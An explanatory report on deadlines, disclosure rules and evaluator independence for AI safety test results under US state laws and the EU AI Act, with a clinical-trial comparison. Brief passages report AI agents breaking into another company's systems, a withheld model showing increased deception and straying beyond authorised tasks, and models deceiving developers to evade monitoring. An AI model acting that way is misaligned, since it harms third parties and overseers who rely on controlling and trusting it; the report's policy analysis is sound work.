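# Publishing AI Safety Evaluation Results: Deadlines, Funding Disclosure and Conflicts of Interest

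## What safety evaluation results are and why their publication is regulated

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities or behaves unsafely, including when someone bypasses its safeguards. Some evaluations measure whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others test the model's behavior, such as whether it deceives its users. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The companies that develop the models do much of this work internally, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. The public learns the results mainly from the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes about a model.

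Until recently, developers alone decided what went into a system card and when it came out. California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time). A system card can serve as this report. The EU's AI Act sets its own duties. The main argument for such rules is that too little information is available about the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended that the state "trust but verify".

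### One test, from design to system card

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a test it built called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Testers give the model a starting point and a goal, then let it work until it succeeds or uses up 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. They run the test ten times, because a model that succeeds on one run may get stuck on the next.

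In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By July the institute had tested an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which finished in 8 of 10 attempts.

The institute interpreted that score to mean that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security if it already had access. It did not make a stronger claim because the simulated network had no defenders and nobody acted on the alarms that the model set off. However, the test also limited the model's token budget, and a larger one would probably have raised the score.

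About forty pages in, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reprints the institute's findings word for word, including the limitations, and states that the institute tested an earlier snapshot, a copy of the model saved before training had finished. The summary on page 2 combines the company's own cyber tests and the institute's in one sentence, which ranks Opus 5 above its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and below the more capable Mythos 5. The institute, however, had found Opus 5 similar to Mythos 5 on its tests. Both statements are defensible. In Anthropic's tests of attacking flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full working attack in 52.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%, so the gap on that skill is real. But it was Anthropic, the developer, that chose which comparison to put in the summary.

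Readers also need the company's frontier AI framework to see why these scores matter. The framework is the company's published procedure for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as past that threshold and applies extra protections, including filters that run while people use the model. It judges that Opus 5 does not reach a higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

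### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) suggests judging how independent a test is by asking, among other things, who controls the funding and access to the model, and whether the testers can publish. The answers depend heavily on who does the testing.

Developers' own staff do most safety evaluations. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. In such evaluations, the company controls the model, pays the testers and decides which results to publish. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers also largely control how the results are interpreted.

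A third-party evaluator is anyone outside the developer who tests a model, paid or not. Paid contractors work on the developer's terms. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline the money. All of them sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Contract excerpts printed with this account define even the tester's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. A contractor may also have other business with its client. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

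Unpaid outside researchers, including academics and nonprofits, find their own funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that most evaluators have only the access that any customer has. Researchers who test a public product don't need the developer's approval to publish, but speakers at a 2024 workshop wanted stronger legal protection for such work, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

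Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and that permission comes with conditions. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements and that it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. METR wrote the public text of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* itself, after the participating companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them access close to that of its own staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. It can only require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it finds the cuts excessive. These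 terms are much less restrictive than the early ones, but it was still up to Anthropic whether to grant them.

Government institutes use public money and decide for themselves what to publish. They depend on the developer for a copy of an unreleased model, but can test a released one without asking. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, covertly tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026 and got usable help with planning an attack from each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The office chose what to leave out of its report, including which chatbot produced each detailed finding.

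An auditor does a different job from all of these. Auditors are outside bodies that check whether a developer met its legal duties or followed its own framework. For example, an evaluator might test whether Opus 5 can take over a network, while an auditor would check whether Anthropic ran the tests that its policy promises. METR has insisted on the difference, writing that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Brundage and colleagues, however, use "frontier AI auditing" for both activities, as long as the outsiders have deep access to non-public information.

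### Late results, selective results and testers with a stake

Customers choosing a model and regulators deciding whether to intervene need its safety test results by the time it is released, but they often get them later or never. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to Reuters and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for only 31 of them, and just nine of those 31 had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, although the companies may have tested some of them privately.

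Results also go out of date. In April the AI Security Institute wrote that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. By July, in the text that Anthropic reprinted, the institute reported that the same model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Independent evaluators can also take months to publish. The Government Accountability Office tested in spring, dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

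Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every published number is accurate. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, gets eight reassuring results and two alarming ones, and publishes only the eight. A reader infers that the model passed every test, when it failed a fifth of them.

The effect on a careful reader is worse than that gap suggests. Say the reader is weighing two possibilities: a safe model, which would pass each test 95% of the time, and a risky one, which would pass 80% of the time. The reader starts at even odds and treats the tests as independent. The full record of eight passes and two failures is about four times as likely to come from the risky model:

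(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) ÷ (0.95⁸ × 0.05²) ≈ 4

The edited record of eight passes, taken at face value, is about four times as likely to come from the safe one:

0.95⁸ ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ 4

Leaving out two results moved the reader from 80% confidence that the model is risky to 80% confidence that it is safe. This calculation treats all ten tests as equally important, which they seldom are. If the missing two concerned biological weapons, eight good scores on other subjects would do little to reassure the reader. Knowing that the developer had run ten tests would have been enough to make the reader cautious.

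How often developers do this is hard to establish, because outsiders have no record of unpublished tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. The motive is easier to see, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have reason to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively.

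The same motive can also influence the tests while they are under way. A developer judges whether its product is too dangerous to release while racing others to release first. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Outside assessors help only if they are free to disagree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early "external" audits in which the developer picked the assessor, paid it and set the scope, and might have been able to veto publishing negative results.

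Control over publication is still in dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people with knowledge of the talks who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

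Funding can sway findings, as researchers have long documented in drug trials, but an evaluator who takes no fee still depends on the developer for future access. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two groups stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They were also franker than most evaluators about what influenced their report. According to Reuters, they told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

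### Separate duties: to publish, to report and to test

If developers must publish their results, customers can use them to compare models and outside researchers can spot badly designed tests. Confidential reports to a regulator don't allow this, but they can include details that would be unsafe to publish, and a regulator with the right powers can order changes. Brundage and colleagues want both channels for audits, with full reports going to company boards and in some cases regulators, and redacted versions to the public. Developers' voluntary promises do not always cover both. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, promises to put its risk evaluation data in its model cards and to warn other developers of severe hazards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no commitment to notify government authorities.

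A duty to publish evaluation results does not require a developer to run any evaluations. A developer that has run none has little to publish, and one that fears a bad result has a reason not to test. Under a duty to test with no duty to publish, evaluations get done but the public may never see the results. Legislators have combined these duties in different ways. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, whereas a California law of September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified evaluators but does not require any company to use one.

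### Reasons for holding back

Testing costs money, and Brundage and colleagues expect more thorough audits to cost more. They also worry that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will bear a cost that their rivals avoid. This is a better argument against a duty to test than against a duty to publish, because a developer that has run a test has already paid most of the cost.

Concerns about trade secrets are harder to dismiss. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. The information a company considers its intellectual property can overlap with the information an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

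Some evaluation details are dangerous to publish. The Government Accountability Office, for example, withheld the prompts that had defeated the chatbots' safeguards. Test questions can also need protection because a model trained on them may score well from memory. The testing company behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* says that it publishes every result but keeps the test items private.

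"The Last Ones" suggests that much can still be published. The institute released the number of steps, the token budget, the score and the reasons for caution, none of which amounts to instructions for an attack. Publication is harder when the details that would convince a sceptic are also those an attacker or a competitor would want.

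## Finding out whether a report is due and by what date

A developer that has finished testing a model must publish a report only if the law covers both the company and the model, and only when the company releases the model to outside users. Three US states have adopted nearly identical rules. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies from the same date, though some of its duties begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

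New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version applies, but it is easy to use the wrong one. Levi and colleagues, writing in July, still give New York a test of $100 million in computing costs and a catastrophe threshold of 100 people. Neither appears in the amended act, which uses California's figures.

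### Which models and companies the laws cover

All three acts define a frontier model by the computing power that went into its training: more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. The count covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts a model that it has already trained. A developer that spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, although neither stage would qualify alone:

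8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. Companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

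It is harder to tell whether a report is due when a company downloads someone else's model and retrains it. The computing power that counts includes what was used for changes to "a preceding foundation model", and none of the acts specifies whose model that has to be. But California and New York also require that the company itself has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, which suggests that light retraining of another developer's model is not enough.

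A developer knows its own total, but outsiders often have to guess it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions, and the state has told it to aim for definitions that people outside the developer can verify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in putting its law into practice.

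A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. A developer with no revenue is therefore large if its parent company's revenue was above the threshold. A developer that passes $500 million for the first time during 2027 becomes large on 1 January 2028.

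Only large developers have to publish safety results. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but a smaller developer's need only include basic facts such as its contact details, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Because size is measured by revenue, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could lawfully release one of the most capable models in the world without publishing any test results.

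The duty to report also depends on whether the tests assess catastrophic risk. All three acts define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer that tests whether its chatbot flatters people, or treats some groups worse than others, can keep those results private.

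New York's act adds the condition that a model be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model on sale across the United States will nearly always meet it. The act also exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

### What counts as deployment

A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system card published a week after the model is late, even if it is thorough.

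All three acts define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require payment, so giving one outside company access can be enough. It excludes access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model. Without that exclusion, a developer would have to publish its report before giving outside testers access, so the report could not include their findings.

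It is hard to tell whether a report is due when a preview has more than one purpose. For example, a developer might give 50 businesses early access and ask for feedback. The businesses are evaluating the model, but they are also using it to write software, which they may sell. None of the acts has a rule for deciding which purpose is primary. The developer makes that judgment first, and a state attorney general may later disagree.

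The Illinois General Assembly widened the exclusion by adding access for "researching" the model. This probably makes less difference than it seems to. A computer scientist who studies how the model behaves is researching it, but a biologist who asks it to analyse proteins is researching proteins and is only a user of the model.

Developers also have a say in what counts as a substantial modification. Each large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how the company decides whether a change is big enough to require a new report. Developers need some discretion, since they update their models constantly and most updates barely affect safety. But a company can set a high threshold and then release a series of updates that each fall below it but together make the model much more dangerous.

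Internal use of a model, however extensive, does not count as deployment. A developer's staff can work with a new model for months, and use it to write much of the company's code, before anyone outside learns that it exists. During this period the states require only confidential reporting. Every three months, a large developer must send officials a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state's emergency management agency in Illinois. The public cannot obtain these summaries under state public-records laws.

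California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to the change. The word "any" also weakens the duty, because a developer that made no assessment during the quarter has nothing to summarise. Its framework must still cover how it assesses internal risks, and it must comply with that framework.

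### The other state deadlines

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The 30 days run from the change, so a developer can release a model under the new version the next day and publish that version and the reasons four weeks later.

The Illinois act gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so that duty appears to take effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. However, a large developer's report has to summarise assessments made under its framework, and the duty to publish a framework does not begin until 1 January 2028. A developer might argue that it has nothing to summarise until then.

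That argument is weak for any company that California already covers. Such a company has a framework, and the Illinois definition includes any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks, whichever law the company wrote them to satisfy. A cautious developer would treat its Illinois report as due from 1 January 2027. It would also prepare its summaries in a machine-readable format, which only Illinois requires.

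Illinois is also the only one of the three states that requires audits. A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first becomes large, whichever is later. For a company that first becomes large on 1 January 2028, the requirement starts on 31 March. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The act sets no date for the auditor to finish, so the publication deadline depends on when the developer receives the report.

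Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, on a much faster schedule and to officials only. California allows 15 days after discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if the deception happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

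### The EU's deadlines

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the American threshold, so a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations can fall under the EU's rules and none of the states'. The Act also has no revenue test like the one in the state laws. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

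That chapter is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the act. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

A company must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of these models. Under the code, it must give final approval to its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, must receive an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of that approval.

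The test results go into a Model Report. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, redacting only what national security laws require. The report is much fuller than the American summary. It includes all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

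A company can delay the Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must meanwhile supply an interim report that justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and describes any material changes the model makes to the wider risk landscape. The detailed evaluation results belong to a different part of the Model Report and can come later, so for up to three weeks after release the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

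The rules for later changes are stricter than those in the American laws. A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. These grounds can include further training, access to new tools or more computing power when the model runs. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the current model is no riskier than a comparable one the company has already assessed.

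A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The code sets no deadline for the summary and exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed. A company could therefore send its report to the AI Office on time and publish nothing. A large developer that releases the same model in California must still publish a summary there by release day, and Europeans can read that summary too.

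The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model for its own tests, require safety measures, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

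The office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the European Commission has told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". If these talks fail, the office can now compel a company to hand over results it is withholding. The new powers do not set a deadline for releasing results to the public.

### Two models without a general release

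The importance of the word "deploy" became clear in 2026, when two leading developers each held back a powerful model.

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

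The organisations in Project Glasswing were third parties that mainly wanted to use the model, not evaluate it. On that reading, letting them use Mythos Preview counted as deployment under California law, and Anthropic had to publish a transparency report when the first of them got access. Partners in such a programme also tell the developer a great deal about how its model performs, but that is hard to see as the main purpose for an organisation busy repairing its own systems.

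OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The public can learn from statements like these that the results were bad, but not how bad they were or how OpenAI measured them.

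None of the three state laws required OpenAI to publish more. SB 53, the only one in force, does not require a report on a model that the developer shelves before any customer can use it. Letting outside evaluators test the model would not have changed this. If OpenAI's staff kept using the model, the company would have had to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. If OpenAI retrained the model and released a successor, the public report would have to cover the successor's assessments but could leave out the original model's failed tests.

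So the public may learn least about the models that do worst in testing, if developers responsibly hold those models back. There are reasons to allow this. A model that outsiders cannot use is less of a danger to them, and a company that had to publish every failure might test less or find reasons to call a bad result a pass. But other developers may be about to repeat the same mistake, and an unreleased model can still do harm inside the company that made it. No state requires even a short notice naming the model and the standard it failed, though such a notice would expose few trade secrets.

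### Working out the dates for one model

Suppose a company called Halyard releases a model on Monday 1 March 2027. Halyard had $2 billion in revenue in 2026, and training the model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so Halyard is a large frontier developer in all three states. It also sells in the EU and has signed the EU code. This is its first model above the EU threshold, and it notified the Commission on 18 January.

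| Date | What Halyard must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Have ownership and contact details on file | New York and Illinois officials |
| 15 February 2027 | Give final approval to its EU safety framework | No one yet |
| 22 February 2027 | Supply the unredacted framework | EU AI Office |
| 1 March 2027 | Publish a transparency report with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | The public |
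| 1 March 2027 | Supply the full Model Report, or an interim one | EU AI Office |
| 22 March 2027 | Supply the full Model Report, if it used the 15-day delay | EU AI Office |
| 1 April 2027, then quarterly | Send a summary of any assessment of internal use | Officials in the three states |
| 9 June 2027 | Publish a framework that it changed on 10 May, with reasons | The public |
| 1 September 2027 | Supply an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | EU AI Office |
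| 1 January 2028 | Have a framework published under Illinois law; annual audits begin | The public |
| 14 June 2028 | Publish the audit report that it received on 15 May | The public and Illinois officials |

Some of these dates rest on assumptions. No state specifies the day the first quarter begins, so the table counts from 1 January 2027. It sets the September date six months after release. Halyard's two EU deadlines for approving its framework, four weeks after notification and two weeks before release, both happen to fall on 15 February. A company that notified the Commission earlier, as it should if it already knew what it was building, would have to approve its framework earlier.

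Developers are most likely to get the date wrong by planning around the launch announcement. If Halyard lets ten customers start using the model on 8 February, its transparency report is due that day, three weeks before the launch on 1 March. The report would still be due on 1 March if Halyard gave the model only to ten outside testers in February.

The audit date is much easier to move. If the auditor had delivered its report on 15 November 2028, Halyard could have waited until 15 December to publish it without breaking the 30-day rule.

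### Voluntary dates, proposals and federal preemption

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made submission compulsory.

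On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The auditors report to the board committee rather than to the public.

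The accord had no dates until 3 December. The companies then agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every date even if its board committee had no audit findings to review and the auditor's report arrived years later.

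In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This wait would depend on how a company uses a model internally, and state laws now require only a confidential summary at that stage. The wait is only a proposal, so developers don't have to plan around it yet.

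Developers have to consider whether the state deadlines will survive, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (preemption). SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Trump administration prefers a single national approach. In December 2025 the president issued an order on state AI regulation that set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). Its job is to challenge state laws that the president considers "onerous", according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

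An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so displacing one requires the task force to win in court or Congress to pass a law. Meanwhile, states have continued to pass and implement their own laws. Pozza, Scott and White see New York's act as in tension with the administration's wish for comprehensive federal legislation, and Illinois passed its act despite the administration's strong opposition. In November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53. Federal policy may become clearer around the start of February 2027, when a separate AI task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The president announced that task force on 4 October 2026, and it has 120 days to report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

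The state laws also allow federal rules to stand in for state ones. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, but only for incident reports, so transparency reports would still be due. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole act if the standard covers incident reporting and requires independent audits at least equivalent to its own. The White House accord would not qualify, because none of its four commitments covers reporting incidents to a government.

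## Choosing a deadline: evidence from clinical trials and research funders

The state AI laws count their deadlines from a model's release, so a developer that never releases a model never has to publish its test results. By contrast, whoever runs a clinical trial in the United States must usually publish the results within a fixed time after collecting the main data, even if the treatment never goes on sale. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 created this duty, and a rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified and widened it. Researchers have had years to measure how often people comply.

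### How the American trial rule works

The US rule *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It exempts phase 1 trials, which are small early tests mainly of a drug's safety, and small feasibility studies of devices.

The sponsor, usually the company, university or agency that started the trial, has to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government website, within 21 days after the first participant enrols, although people often describe this as registration in advance. The entry gives the treatment, the planned number of participants, the expected end date and the outcomes the sponsor intends to measure. It also identifies the primary outcome, the one that matters most, which in a trial of a blood-pressure drug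 might be the average fall in pressure after 12 weeks.

Once a trial's registry entry is public, anyone can notice if the trial ends and no results appear. Readers can also see if the sponsor planned to count heart attacks but reported only cholesterol levels.

The results are due one year after the primary completion date, the day the last participant is examined or treated to collect data on the primary outcome. This deadline also applies to trials that the sponsor stops early. The sponsor must report how many people started and finished, the results for every primary and secondary outcome, and tables of deaths and other harms. It must also supply the protocol, which sets out how the trial would work. Outcomes that take longer to measure have their own one-year deadlines, so a sponsor can't hold back the main result because a five-year follow-up is still running.

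Since 2017 the rule has also covered products that the FDA has never approved, so a company that abandons a drug after a bad trial still has to publish the trial's results.

A sponsor can delay the deadline by certifying, before the year is up, that it is still developing an unapproved product or is seeking approval for a new use of an approved one. The results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the product for that use, or after certain other events, such as the sponsor withdrawing its application, but no later than two years after the certification. If a trial's primary completion date was 1 March 2025 and the sponsor certified on 28 February 2026, it could wait until 28 February 2028, almost three years after collecting the data. A sponsor can also request extensions for good cause, but waiting for a journal to publish the results does not count as good cause.

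The EU also allows 12 months for trials of medicines. Under its current Clinical Trials Regulation, the 12 months start at the end of the whole trial, which can be later than the American starting date. The sponsor must also add a summary that a layperson can understand.

### How often sponsors meet the deadline

The main study of compliance is DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). They downloaded the entire registry repeatedly between March 2018 and September 2019, and used the criteria in the 2017 rule to work out which trials were due to report results. Of 4,209 due trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported to the site on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. The share reporting on time stopped improving in July 2018.

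These figures exclude another 666 trials that had passed the one-year mark but had lawfully postponed their results with a certificate of delay. They made up nearly one in seven of all trials past that mark. The study also checked only whether results had reached the registry, so some of the missing results may have appeared in journals.

The deadline did affect behaviour. Submissions rose sharply as it approached, but the median trial reported after 424 days, about two months late. DeVito and colleagues suggest that an apparent lack of enforcement may explain why so many sponsors missed the deadline. After adjustment for other differences between trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-industry sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time.

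Experience made an even bigger difference. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors. This is mildly encouraging for rules aimed at large AI developers, which release models often and employ people to write the reports. A small nonprofit or university group that tests a model once a year is more like the sponsors that struggled to report on time.

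The newest official figure is only a little better. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by the rule had no results on the site, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 data. The two analyses used different methods, so the real improvement could be larger or smaller. The FDA gave no figure for reporting on time. It had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, and in October it sent formal noncompliance letters to the companies Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

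Reporting can be much worse where no law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 overdue trials had no results on the American site in October 2020, about nine in ten of those it examined. By its count, US law covered only four of them. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the law, because British researchers had less reason to use an American website and many probably published elsewhere.

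*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* also searched for journal articles and found a better record. It followed 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion dates between 2014 and 2017, mostly before the new rule took effect. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 58% had reported in some form within two years and 81% within five. Five years is a long wait for a doctor choosing a treatment and would be far too long for someone choosing an AI model.

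### What research funders require

Funders can also require publication and enforce the requirement by stopping payment. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) lists the loss of government grant funding among the risks for sponsors that ignore the trial rule.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, goes further than the law. Since January 2017 it has required researchers to register every clinical trial it funds and report the results, including for phase 1 trials and trials of behavioural treatments. The deadlines are the same as in the federal rule. NIH can suspend or end the grant of a researcher who misses them, and can take the missed deadline into account when the researcher next applies for funding.

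For articles accepted by a journal on or after 1 July 2025, NIH's public access policy requires grantees to deposit the accepted manuscript in PubMed Central, a free online archive, where the public can read it from the day of publication. The previous policy allowed a delay of up to 12 months. NIH can withhold further funding until the grantee complies. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, likewise requires immediate free access to peer-reviewed articles and can reduce the grants of those who don't provide it. Grantees must also share their results as soon as feasible, unless this would harm their legitimate interests.

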